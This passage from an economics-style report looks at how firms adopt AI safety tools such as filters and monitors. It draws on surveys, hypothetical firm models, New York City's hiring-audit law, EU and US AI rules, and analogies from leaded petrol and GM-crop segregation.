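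A firm's supplier may also affect its use of safety tools. Chang and colleagues found that 90% of hospitals with the leading supplier of electronic health records used predictive AI, compared with 50% of those with other suppliers. Hospitals with the leading supplier were also more likely to test their models. The supplier might make testing easier, or hospitals with more resources might choose that supplier.

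A small firm may also have little to gain. DSIT asked businesses what their most disruptive cyber breach of the past year had cost them. The median answer was £0, and the 95th percentile was £4,000. Probably few of these breaches involved AI, and a survey of this size is unlikely to capture rare disasters well. But a manager who expects losses this small will not spend much on a monitor, however much it might protect other people.

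Customers can narrow the gap between large and small firms. DSIT found that in one year, the share of large businesses requiring suppliers to hold Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, rose from 10% to 26%, and the share of small businesses holding it rose from 5% to 12%. A small firm may want the certificate mainly to keep a client, in which case its decision to get certified depends more on the client's size than on its own.

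Regulation explains only part of the difference between sectors. McKinsey gives its highest maturity scores to financial services and to technology, media and telecommunications. Both groups spend heavily on computing, but many software companies, unlike banks, have no regulatory supervisors. In DSIT's interviews, organisations in highly regulated fields such as healthcare were more likely to check suppliers formally, while many smaller organisations elsewhere did not check them at all. One medium-sized business in wholesale or retail bought a customer database without multi-factor authentication even though the interviewee had raised the problem beforehand.

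McKinsey also reports that organisations investing at least $25m in responsible AI had higher maturity scores and were more likely to gain substantially from AI. It presents the investment as a cause of the gains, but the figures fit equally well with the explanation that large, profitable firms can afford both ambitious AI projects and the people to supervise them.

### A filtered chatbot and unapproved tools

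A firm's own records can overstate how deeply it has adopted a safety tool, because staff may use AI without the firm's knowledge. Deloitte found that just under 60% of workers at the surveyed firms had company-approved AI tools. In EY's survey, 45% of executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year caused by employees using unauthorised AI tools.

A hypothetical insurer with 5,000 employees gives 3,000 of them an approved chatbot. They send it 600,000 requests a month, all of which pass through a filter, so the insurer counts itself as a full adopter with a depth of 100%. But another 1,000 employees, who have no approved chatbot, send 200,000 requests a month through private accounts, and 500 of the employees with the approved chatbot send another 100,000 that way. The filter covers 600,000 of 900,000 requests, so its true depth is 67%.

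A stricter filter could do harm. Suppose 12,000 requests to the approved chatbot contain customer records, and the insurer sets the filter to block them. Employees give up on 8,000 and send the other 4,000 through private accounts. Previously, all 12,000 went to a supplier whose contract required it to protect the data. If a record sent through a private account does more than three times as much expected harm as one sent to the approved supplier, the stricter filter increases total harm, even though its log records 12,000 blocked requests.

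The insurer could instead give the approved chatbot to everyone. It has already paid to set up the filter, so the main extra costs are licences and computing. If the 1,000 employees without access switched to it completely, depth would rise to 89%. A monitor on the company network could help find the remaining private use, but it would miss employees who use their own phones.

The insurer may have little financial reason to look for leaks. A leak through a private account is hard to trace, and the insurer can truthfully tell a client or auditor that its chatbot has a filter. Looking would also make its record worse, because a company that monitors its network closely will find more leaks than one that doesn't. Some of the 45% in EY's survey may therefore be among the better-protected firms.

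### Why survey shares can overstate protection

Recording only whether a firm uses safety tools hides differences between its uses of AI. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, argues that researchers should count individual applications, because one firm may use many that differ in purpose, technology and supplier. A bank that monitors its trading agent but none of its twenty assistants would then count as one protected application out of 21, rather than as one protected firm.

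Small changes in definitions can greatly change the results. Castellacci cites a study in which 7% of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, but 17% used it in any business function. Estimates of hospital testing differ in a similar way. Chang and colleagues found that 80% of AI-using hospitals evaluated at least some models for accuracy in 2023. MedTech Dive reports a figure of 61% from a study of the same survey, but that study looked at testing on a hospital's own data.

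Reported incident rates vary even more. About 8% of organisations in McKinsey's trust survey reported an AI-related incident, compared with 55% in Georgian's. Georgian's respondents chose from a list of incidents, and 40% reported made-up AI output that caused a business error. Many firms would not call that an incident unless they saw it on a list. A researcher using incident rates to judge whether tools work could reach opposite conclusions from the two surveys.

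Survey respondents may not know the answer, or may make their firm look better than it is. When DSIT asked about Cyber Essentials and two related standards, 18% of businesses could not tell whether they met any of them, although Ipsos had spoken to the person most responsible for cyber security. Questions about how well AI monitors work are even harder to answer.

Surveys that over-represent large firms produce higher averages. Nearly nine in ten of the people Tinkoff and colleagues surveyed said their organisation used AI, more than four times the share in official American statistics. Over a third of the respondents whose company's revenue was known worked for firms with revenue of at least $1bn. Pan and colleagues recruited partly through their own professional networks and university events, and they warn against treating their percentages as estimates of how common a practice is.

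The share of firms that report using a safety tool can be much larger than the share of AI use that the tool protects. In a hypothetical case, 46% of firms report monitoring, half of those firms act on the alerts, and monitors at that half cover 40% of AI use. If all firms use equal amounts of AI, monitors whose alerts get a response cover about 9% of AI use.

Surveys can also miss protections such as filters that developers build into hosted models. DSIT found that 24% of businesses reported technical controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers, but only 5% reported holding the certificate, so counting certificates would have missed most of the firms that reported the controls.

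Survey questions can measure depth without being much longer. In the hospital survey, asking whether a check covered all, most, some or few models was enough to reveal a change in depth. Researchers surveying other deployers could ask about each important application separately, and about when someone last acted on an alert.

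## How compliance rules change who adopts and when

A compliance rule is a law, contract or standard that requires a safety tool or penalises its absence. Avoiding the penalty adds to the yearly benefit of adopting the tool, so a firm reaches its adoption threshold sooner.

### Penalties and detection

In the timing example, the threshold starts at $400,000 a year and falls by 30% a year. Suppose a regulator imposes an expected penalty of $50,000 a year on every firm without the tool. The table gives the adoption dates, in years from now, for four invented firms. The last firm would lose money running the tool, so it would never adopt voluntarily.

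| Yearly benefit without the rule | Adoption date without the rule | Adoption date with the rule | Years gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 2.31 | 1.57 | 0.74 |
| $100,000 | 4.62 | 3.27 | 1.35 |
| $50,000 | 6.93 | 4.62 | 2.31 |
| −$30,000 | never | 9.99 | – |

The rule brings adoption forward most for the least willing firms, because $50,000 is a large addition to a small benefit. For a firm with a positive benefit b that would otherwise wait, a penalty p brings adoption forward by ln(1 + p/b)/0.3 years, as long as b + p stays below $400,000. A firm with a benefit of $400,000 adopts at once with or without the rule.

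In the group with a median benefit of $100,000, the penalty changes late adoption much more than early adoption. The share of firms adopting at once rises only from 8% to 11%, and the time until half have adopted falls from 4.6 years to 3.3. But after 6.9 years, when the threshold has fallen to $50,000, every firm has adopted, compared with 76% without the rule.

Whether pushing the last firms to adopt is good for society depends on why they were reluctant. Some gain little from the tool because the harm it prevents falls on other people, and a penalty close to the size of that harm corrects their decision. Others gain little because their AI systems can't do much damage, and a flat penalty only makes them buy a tool that prevents almost no harm.

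A firm's expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the yearly chance of having to pay it. The $50,000 expected penalty could come from a $500,000 fine that one violator in ten pays each year. If only one in twenty pays, the three firms with positive benefits adopt 0.4, 0.7 and 1.4 years sooner, instead of 0.7, 1.4 and 2.3.

Doubling the fine would make up for this only if firms could pay it. A firm that owns $200,000 can lose no more than that, so if regulators catch one violator in ten, it expects to pay at most $20,000 a year. If its benefit is $50,000, it adopts 1.1 years sooner, compared with 2.3 years sooner if it could pay the full fine. Regulators can speed up adoption by such firms more by inspecting them more often than by raising the fine.

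### New York City's audits of hiring software

Compliance with New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, is unusually well documented for an AI rule. The law covers employers that use automated tools to help decide whom to hire or promote. Its main duty, as summarised in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024), is that an independent auditor must test the tool for bias before its first use and every year afterwards, and a summary must be public. This test is an evaluation in the terms used here. Employers must also tell candidates that they use such a tool.

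The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the tool selects people from different groups. If a tool advances 50% of men and 35% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American employment regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.5 meets its audit duty by publishing the result, though the employer may still be breaking other laws.

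The prescribed measure also depends on choices that the law leaves open. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which a language model rated 801 real applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. When only a score of 5 counted as selection, Black and Hispanic applicants were selected at higher rates than white applicants, though the estimates were imprecise. When a score of 4 was enough, white applicants had the higher rate, and at 3 the rates were nearly equal. An employer could therefore change its ratios by changing the cut-off score.

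The fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting. The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and *Null Compliance* reports no known complaints.

Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law covers them. It applies only if they rely solely on the tool's score, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule other conclusions, including human ones. Two employers could therefore use the same software and only one would need an audit. *Auditing Work* (2024), based on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners, found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so far that most companies considered their tools exempt. The law also places no duty on the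 vendors that build the software, partly because many are outside the city's jurisdiction, and auditors struggled to get data from them.

Few audits appeared. Gaebler and colleagues cite a count of 19 audits in the law's first six months. *Null Compliance* reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports (5%) and 13 notices to candidates (3%). By early November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues (2025) had found 44 public reports covering 116 audits.

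Nobody outside the firms knows how many of the 391 the law covered, so the 5% is not a compliance rate. An employer with no published report may use no such tool, have decided that its tool is exempt, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that it chose not to publish. Researchers can count the firms that comply but cannot tell these other cases apart, a situation the study calls "null compliance".

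An employer that considers only its own costs might well choose not to publish. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 a year and publishing it adds $30,000 to expected legal costs, because applicants could use the results in a discrimination claim. Even at the maximum fine, complying saves money only if the yearly chance of being fined is above 9%. An employer with a bad result has even less reason to publish, because its legal costs would rise more. This may help explain why nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8.

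The city was unlikely to catch a violator. In December 2025 the state comptroller, New York's chief auditor, called enforcement "ineffective" in a published review, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's team examined 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where the city's agency had found one. If all 17 were real violations, the agency caught about 6% of those in the companies it checked. Most employers in the city could expect no check at all. The agency had the most trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI, according to a summary of the review posted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

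DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* describes the city's promise to improve enforcement. Better inspections would raise the expected penalty, but a firm that fears a fine could still escape the law's scope by giving the software's score slightly less weight.

### Fixed costs and size cut-offs

Complying with a rule often costs more than the price of the tool. Suppose the $50,000 rule also requires adopters to file a yearly auditor's report that costs $30,000, whatever the firm's size. Adopting saves a firm $50,000 in penalties but adds $30,000 for the report, so the rule raises its benefit by only $20,000. The firm with a benefit of $50,000 adopts 1.1 years sooner instead of 2.3. If the report costs more than $50,000, firms do better to pay the penalty, and the rule no longer affects when they adopt the tool.

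A fixed cost can also lead small firms to stop using AI. A dental practice that gains $10,000 a year from its booking chatbot would switch it off if the rule required a $30,000 report. Switching it off prevents any harm the chatbot might have done, but the practice never adopts a safety tool, and patients lose a service that may have been safe.

The GDPR, the EU data protection law that came into force in 2018, shows how such costs can vary with firm size. *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies with more and less exposure to European customers and found that exposed companies' profits fell by about 8% on average. Profits fell almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected. The GDPR imposes different duties from a rule on safety tools, so these figures can't be applied directly to such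 a rule, but under both kinds of rule large firms can spread the cost of lawyers, record-keeping and software over more customers.

Lawmakers often exempt firms below a certain size, which gives firms near the cut-off a reason to stay small. Suppose a rule requires firms with revenue of at least $500m to adopt a tool that costs $2m a year. A firm just below the cut-off that keeps 10% of extra revenue as profit would need to reach $520m to cover that cost. If it expects to reach only $510m, it makes more profit by staying just below $500m and not adopting the tool.

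The economists Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen found that an unusually large number of French firms stop growing just below 50 employees, the size at which many labour rules begin to apply. An AI developer can stay below a cut-off based on training compute more easily than an employer can stay below one based on staff numbers, because the developer chooses how much computing to use for every model.

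A revenue cut-off also exempts the firms with the weakest incentives to adopt safety tools. A small firm may have too few assets to pay damages in full, so liability gives it little reason to adopt them. Exempting it from a rule on safety tools removes the other source of pressure. Exemptions make more sense for firms whose products can do little harm than for firms with low revenue.

### Deadlines

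Most rules take effect on an announced date. In the timing example, a penalty that starts in three years does not make any firm adopt before then, because it costs firms nothing until it starts. When the penalty starts, every firm that has not yet adopted and whose benefit plus $50,000 exceeds the threshold does so. Among the invented firms, the share of adopters would jump from 31% to 45%.

Firms may also postpone purchases they would otherwise have made. The firm with a benefit of $200,000 would normally adopt after 2.3 years, but it may wait until the deadline if it isn't yet clear which tools will meet the standard. Waiting the extra eight months costs it only about $13,000, because the price is falling in the meantime. If it buys early and has to replace the tool, the second set-up costs about $380,000, so a 4% chance of replacement is enough to justify waiting. Regulators can avoid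 this delay by publishing the technical standard early or by promising to accept tools that firms bought before the deadline.

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, was due to apply most of its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026. According to The National Law Review, an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. In the invented example, if the deadline moved back by 16 months, the 14% of firms that would have adopted on the original date would instead adopt on their own schedules, up to 15 months later. A firm that had prepared for August 2026 spent its money early and may be slower to believe the next deadline.

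### What AI laws require

The table compares the main duties and the largest fines for them.

| Rule | Who has duties | Main requirement | From | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers; further duties for the most capable models | For the most capable models, evaluation, risk reduction and incident reports | August 2025 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher |
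| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Suppliers and deployers in listed areas | Suppliers assess the system before sale; deployers monitor it and keep logs | December 2027 or August 2028 | The same, with lower limits for small firms |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing; most duties need revenue above $500m | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | January 2026 | $1m per violation |
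| New York State's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 | $1m, then $3m for later violations |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers | Yearly bias audit and notice to candidates | July 2023 | $1,500 per violation per day |

The California and New York State laws require little that the leading developers had not already promised. Twelve companies had a safety framework by the end of 2025, before either law applied. A company can now be fined for breaking its own promises, but a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one. A developer could therefore comply while testing its models very little, which is a case of proxy compliance.

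The EU's rules come closer to requiring safety tools. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, and deployers of high-risk systems must monitor them in use. Because both groups have duties, a minimum standard for one is less likely to lead the other to do less. When a European employer buys hiring software, both the employer and the vendor will have duties, whereas Local Law 144 leaves out the vendor.

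California's fines matter less to large firms than the EU's. A developer with revenue of $20bn faces a fine of at most $1m (0.005% of its revenue) for a first violation in California, and up to $600m under the EU's 3% limit. If avoiding one violation would cost it $5m, the California fine alone would not justify the expense. Its lawyers may still recommend compliance, because a public finding of a violation could scare customers or serve as evidence in a lawsuit.

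### Refineries and the end of leaded petrol

These AI laws are too recent to show how rules change the order in which firms adopt over decades. American oil refineries provide a longer record. In the 1970s the US government began to limit the lead that refineries could add to petrol to raise its octane rating. Refineries that used less lead had to raise the rating in other ways, such as installing isomerisation units, which rearrange molecules in the fuel.

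Kerr and Newell (2003), in *Policy-Induced Technology Adoption*, followed refineries from 1971 to 1995 and found that stricter lead limits made them more likely to install the units. Large and technically sophisticated refineries, for which the change cost less, adopted sooner. This is a rank effect like the one among British engineering plants.

The form of the rule also mattered. For several years in the 1980s, a refinery that used less lead than its limit could sell the difference to one that used more. Trading made low-cost refineries more likely to adopt relative to high-cost ones. It rewards firms that can adopt cheaply for doing more than the rule requires, whereas a flat penalty has the most effect on the least willing firms. Trading also let the industry reach a given total of lead use at a lower cost.

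AI regulators would find trading difficult because they have no unit comparable to a gram of lead. The lead in a refinery's gasoline is easy to measure, and a gram from one refinery does roughly as much damage as a gram from another. An extra monitor at one bank does not make up for a missing filter on a model that could help someone build a weapon. Regulators could more easily copy stricter limits announced in advance. The refineries' response to such limits supports the timing rule's prediction that firms adopt a technology sooner when going without it costs more.

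### Why one rule for all sectors is generally not enough

Governments can also regulate the use of AI itself. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) models how fast society should adopt a powerful new technology while still learning about its harms. The model is about adopting AI, not safety tools, but it helps explain when a uniform rule works. It divides the economy into many sectors, each using either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, each sector using it suffers harm in proportion to the technology's capability, and some sectors cannot switch back to the old one.

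Let Q_O and Q_N be the quality of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N their growth rates, and ρ the discount rate. A sector produces αQ_N with the new technology, and a disaster would cause harm of δQ_N a year there. The chance that a disaster is coming is μ, it arrives at rate λ if it is coming, and a sector using the technology gets stuck with it with probability η. A sector should switch when

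αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) − (α − δ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching now. The right side is the expected loss from getting stuck, which includes the old technology's lost output and the lasting harm. As time passes without a disaster, μ falls, so the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm should switch first.

Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate the model with a discount rate of 4% and an old technology that improves by 2% a year. They set the initial chance that a disaster is coming at 20% and the average wait for one at 20 years. They assume that half of the sectors using the new technology could not switch back, and that the yearly harm ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The table gives the share of sectors that should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened, calculated from their formula.

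| Year | New technology improves 2.6% a year | New technology improves 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0.4% |
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

The faster technology should start spreading earlier but take much longer to reach every sector. A more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because its benefits keep growing, society loses relatively little by waiting. This result depends on assuming that harm grows in step with capability. The numbers are illustrative, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the true values are.

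Without rules, firms switch to the technology too soon because they count only the harm they would bear themselves. A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector. A uniform tax delays every firm but cannot change the order in which they switch. Suppose a disaster would cause yearly harm of five times output in social media and twice output in accounting, and that social media firms would bear only a fifth of their harm while accounting firms would bear all of theirs. At the lower growth rate, accounting should switch after about 29 years and social media after about 43. Without rules, accounting still switches after about 29 years, but social media switches after about 18. Any uniform tax high enough to hold social media back until year 43 would delay accounting past that year.

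As an alternative, Acemoglu and Lensman propose letting the less harmful sectors choose freely when to adopt, while barring the others until the technology has proved relatively safe. In the example, barring social media until year 43 would lead each sector to adopt at the right date. The government needs to know which sectors could do the most harm, but it does not need a separate tax for each.

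A flat penalty for going without a safety tool has the same weakness as the uniform tax. It makes every firm that would have waited adopt sooner, but the firm with the highest private benefit still adopts first, even if another firm's tool would protect far more people. Regulators who want the most dangerous uses covered first need penalties or deadlines that differ by use, which the EU tries to provide with its list of high-risk uses.

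Safety tools would also change how fast sectors should adopt AI. If monitors halved the chance that a sector gets stuck with a harmful use, the best share of sectors using the slower-growing technology after 30 years would rise from 29% to 73%. A rule that speeds up the use of working safety tools could therefore justify adopting AI faster.

### Testing before approval

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however many sectors use the technology. In practice, society can learn from limited use. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model a developer that can release a system to everyone or first beta test it on a small group of users. Wider use harms people who did not choose it. The developer is assumed to expect less of this harm than the public does.

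A tax equal to the harm that occurs would work if everyone had the same expectations. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little tax and releases the system too widely. A tax set in advance could correct for this optimism, but only if the regulator knew what the developer believed. Developers would have a reason to say they are worried, because the correct tax is lower for pessimists. Limited liability further weakens taxes on actual harm.

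Guerreiro and colleagues propose to regulate quantities in two stages:

1. If uncertainty about the harm is low, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise, it caps the number of users during a first test.
2. After the test, the regulator uses the results to allow full release or to order the developer to withdraw the system.

The regulator never needs to learn the developer's beliefs, because it sets the cap from its own estimate. The best number of test users is

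κ × [aΛN/κ]^(1/(1 − a))

where N is the population, κ is the number of users that guarantees an informative test, a is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how quickly extra users stop adding information, and Λ is the value of the information relative to the cost of obtaining it. The number cannot exceed κ. Suppose the population is a million, κ is 100,000 and a is 0.5. If the regulator estimates Λ at 0.05, the best test has 6,250 users. A developer that estimates it at 0.15, because it ignores some of the harm, would want 56,250.

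Guerreiro and colleagues point out that Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, resembles such a test. A developer may therefore run a limited test without a rule, although it would usually make the test larger than society would want. The EU's regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out AI systems under supervision, are closer to a mandatory test.

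The proposal fits hosted models best, because a developer cannot recall an open-weight model after a bad test. If a release cannot be reversed, the best policy in the theoretical model is to allow or forbid it at the start. An open-weight developer could still run a hosted trial first, though the trial would miss harm that appears only after others modify the AI model.

The result depends heavily on the regulator's beliefs. Guerreiro and colleagues use those beliefs to measure social welfare, so even a regulator that is too fearful would, by definition, choose well. They also assume that testing has no fixed cost and produces information that both sides can see. Tests on a few thousand ordinary users could easily miss the rare misuse that matters most, so developers also employ specialists to attack their systems.

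The model does not include the safety tools a developer might use during the test. But a required test still works as a rule on evaluation, one that depends on how much the regulator knows rather than how much the developer gains. A firm would have to evaluate even if its own benefit from doing so were far below its adoption threshold.

### Insurers and buyers as private regulators

Insurers can penalize a firm for lacking a safety tool even if no law requires one. Suppose a tool would prevent $150,000 of a hypothetical firm's losses each year. Uninsured, the firm adopts it after 3.3 years. If an insurer covers 80% of those losses and charges the same premium with or without the tool, the firm gains only $30,000 a year from adopting and waits 8.6 years. An annual premium discount of $120,000 for firms with the tool would bring the wait back to 3.3 years.

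An insurer that refuses to cover AI losses also restores the firm's incentive to prevent them, because the firm again bears them all. Guerreiro and colleagues report that major insurers have tried to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. But an exclusion adds little incentive to prevent harm to outsiders that the firm could never afford to pay for, and it leaves the victims without an insurer to claim from.

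Conditions in an insurance policy work like a rule only if the insurer checks them, and insurers will tend to reward what is easiest to check, such as whether a filter is installed. But an insurer facing a claim has a reason to investigate the incident, and refusing to pay because nobody read the filter's alerts would be a more effective penalty than many fines.

Evidence on these effects is thin. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated 300 firms, using a language model to make their decisions. With insurance available, 84% of the firms had adopted AI by the end, compared with 75% without it, and fewer went bankrupt. The simulation measured adoption of AI, not of safety tools, and held constant the tendency of insured firms to take less care, so it cannot show whether insurance would make AI use safer. If firms adopt more AI because insurers will pay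 for the losses, the need for safety tools may grow faster than the use of them.

Large buyers also set private rules, as some British companies do by requiring suppliers to hold the Cyber Essentials certificate. Suppose a small supplier would gain $50,000 a year from a filter, and a client that brings in another $60,000 a year starts to require one. Adopting the filter is now worth $110,000 a year to the supplier, so it adopts after 4.3 years instead of 6.9. Until then, it is better off losing the client than adopting. If the client brought in $350,000 a year, the supplier would adopt at once.

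Buyers can often spot missing paperwork more easily than a public regulator can, because a supplier has to show its paperwork to win the contract. Their requirements also reach small firms that a law exempts. But buyers ask for protection against harm to themselves, such as leaks of their data, and have much less reason to ask about harm to others. Suppliers that sell only to consumers may never face these requirements.

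## How rules that keep products, customers or systems apart change adoption

When a client starts to require a filter, the supplier can apply it to all its AI use or only to its work for that client. Filtering only the client's work takes less computing, but the supplier must then pay to keep that work separate from everything else. Many rules leave firms this choice, but some require separation.

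A mandate specifies what a firm must protect. For example, a law might require a filter on every chatbot that gives medical advice. A segregation rule requires or rewards keeping covered products, customers or systems apart from uncovered ones. The two often occur together. A mandate that covers only part of a firm's business rewards separation, even unintentionally, because a firm that can show where the covered part ends has less to protect. The table gives an example of each kind of separation.

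| What the firm keeps apart | Example | How the boundary can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Ordinary grain and genetically modified grain | Pollen drifts between fields, or a silo mixes the two |
| Customers | Vetted security researchers and the general public | A vetted user shares or loses a password |
| Systems | A shop's card-payment computers and its other computers | An intruder finds a connection between them |
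| Jurisdictions | A European version of a model and a version for everyone else | People in Europe use results produced elsewhere |

### Filtering everything or only the regulated part

A hypothetical firm sends 10 million requests a year to its AI systems, and a rule requires a filter on the 10% that concern regulated customers. The filter costs one cent per request, so filtering everything costs $100,000 a year. Filtering only the regulated requests costs $10,000 a year, plus $60,000 for separate servers, logins and checks. The firm separates the regulated requests because the total is only $70,000. If the filter's cost falls to half a cent per request, the total with separation is $65,000 and filtering everything costs $50,000, so the firm filters everything.

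Let c be the filter's cost per request, N the number of requests, s the regulated share and K the yearly cost of separation. Separating is cheaper when

c × (1 − s) × N > K

The left side is what the firm saves by leaving the unregulated requests unfiltered. In the example, the two choices cost the same when the filter costs two thirds of a cent. Anthropic's filters now need much less computing than before, which by this reasoning should make firm-wide filtering more common.

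If the cost of separation is fixed, growth in AI use favours separating regulated requests over filtering everything. When filtering costs half a cent per request, the firm goes back to separating once its traffic passes about 13.3 million requests a year. A larger share of regulated requests favours firm-wide filtering. When filtering costs one cent per request, the firm filters everything if more than 40% of its requests are regulated.

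The firm may also benefit from filtering the unregulated requests. If the filter costs one cent per request and prevents losses worth 0.4 cents on each unregulated one, filtering the other 9 million costs the firm a net $54,000. That is less than the $60,000 for separation, so the firm filters everything. If a firm does separate, we can infer that it expects little private gain from using the tool outside the regulated part, though other people could still gain a lot.

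Separation also tends to last, because part of its cost is sunk. Suppose the filter's cost per request starts at one cent and falls by 30% a year while traffic stays the same. If separation costs $60,000 every year, the firm switches to filtering everything after about 16 months. If most of that money was a one-time cost of building the boundary and upkeep costs only $20,000 a year, the firm waits five years. If traffic also grows by 30% a year, the bill for filtering the unregulated part never falls, and the firm never switches.

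### Two kinds of crop in neighbouring fields

Economists have modelled segregation rules in most detail for genetically modified (GM) crops. Some consumers refuse to eat them, and EU law requires a label on food containing GM material unless the amount is below 0.9% and unavoidable. Farmers can lose the market for unlabelled crops if pollen from a neighbour's GM field contaminates their harvest.

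Desquilbet and Poret (2012), in *How do GM / non GM coexistence regulations affect markets and welfare*, studied two remedies. One is an isolation distance, which requires GM farmers to plant part of their land with an ordinary variety. The other is compensation for farmers when buyers will pay only the price of the ordinary, mixed crop for their harvest. Farmers in the model differ in their production costs, consumers differ in how much they will pay for quality, and prices adjust until neither group has reason to change its choices. Each GM farmer saves the same amount by growing the GM crop. Desquilbet and Poret report that their main results hold if the savings differ, although compensation then also benefits the farmers who keep their crop separate.

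For both crops to stay on the market, farmers must earn the same from each. Let d be the saving per tonne from the GM crop, e the share of a GM farmer's land under the ordinary variety, and h the chance that buyers downgrade a separated harvest. The model then implies that the separated crop must sell at a premium of

(1 − e) × d / (1 − h)

Suppose d, the saving from growing the GM crop, is €20 a tonne and, without any rule, buyers downgrade half of the separated harvest. The premium has to be €40 a tonne, because a farmer who keeps the crop apart collects the premium only half the time. In the model, a rule that puts a tenth of GM land under the ordinary variety lowers the chance of downgrading to 45% and the saving to €18. The premium falls to about €33, and more consumers buy the separated crop. Consumers of the mixed crop pay more and farmers earn less, so total welfare rises only under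 certain conditions. It is more likely to rise if consumers strongly dislike GM food and the GM crop saves farmers little.

Full compensation from public funds halves the premium in this example, to €20. But for every tonne sold as separated, buyers downgrade another, and taxpayers pay its grower €20. Consumers who already bought the separated crop gain €20 a tonne, which equals what taxpayers lose. Consumers who start buying it gain less than the €20 that taxpayers pay, since they thought the crop too expensive at a premium of €40. Total welfare therefore falls as long as both crops remain on the market. Compensation doesn't reduce contamination either. Nobody can trace pollen to a particular field, so GM farmers have no reason to be more careful.

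Without an isolation rule, there may be no separate non-GM crop, because too much of it would lose its premium. Desquilbet and Poret conclude that regulators cannot take the absence of this market as proof that nobody wants it. A regulator could make the same mistake about safety tools if it looked only at current demand for filtered products. A strict enough isolation rule can instead push the GM crop off the market, which also leaves consumers without a choice.

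The model had been tested very little in practice by 2012. According to Desquilbet and Poret, Spain grew 90% of the EU's GM maize and enforced no coexistence rules. Portugal had applied such rules, with good compliance and no farmer needing compensation, but only about 4% of its maize crop was GM.

### Who pays for two supply channels

Keeping two kinds of grain apart also raises costs for farmers and traders who don't care about the difference. Bullock and Desquilbet (2002), in *The economics of non-GMO segregation and identity preservation*, found that most of the cost in the United States came from reorganising the grain-handling system rather than from cleaning machinery or testing. When handlers must reserve some bins and routes for one kind of grain, their storage sites are too few and too large, and many are in the wrong places.

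Desquilbet and Bullock (2003), in *Who Pays the Costs of Non-GMO Segregation and Identity Preservation*, built this into a model in which farmers do differ in what they gain. Those with the highest weed-control costs save most from a herbicide-resistant GM crop. If x is the separated crop's share of total output, the costs of separation per unit are

Separated channel: δ + ε(1 − x)

Ordinary channel: γx

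*Welfare Effects of Non-GMO Identity Preservation* (2003), by Desquilbet and Bullock, simulates the European rapeseed market with a model in which δ covers tests and contracts, while ε and γ measure how much each channel's costs rise with the other's size. As the separated channel grows, it gets cheaper to use and the ordinary channel gets more expensive.

| Consumers who refuse GM food | Separation cost per tonne, separated channel | Separation cost per tonne, ordinary channel | Price premium for the separated crop |
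|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | €20.7 | €0.7 | €20.0 |
| 25% | €17.1 | €3.3 | €13.8 |
| 50% | €12.7 | €6.7 | €9.1 |
| 75% | €8.0 | €10.1 | €5.8 |

Consumers who refuse GM food always pay more than they would if everyone accepted it. If only the separated channel bore separation costs, consumers who accept GM food would gain from other people's refusal, because lower demand would make the GM crop cheaper. With costs in both channels, they lost in the simulation once a quarter of consumers refused. Data on separation costs were scarce, so Desquilbet and Bullock based their estimates on price premiums for soybeans and advise reading the results in relative terms.

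The two channels can coexist only if farmers do not react too strongly to changes in cost. If they do, each farmer who switches makes the channel they left more expensive, which leads more farmers to switch, much as one firm's adoption leads to another's in the tipping models.

Something similar can happen inside a firm that keeps filtered and unfiltered AI requests apart. In the invented example, the $60,000 boundary costs two thirds of a cent for each of the 9 million unfiltered requests. If customers' demands for filtering cut these to 1 million, the boundary costs six cents for each, and the firm will close the unfiltered channel even if filtering still costs one cent per request. Large customers that ask for filters could therefore lead the firm to filter requests from customers who never asked.

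### Where the comparison with crops fails

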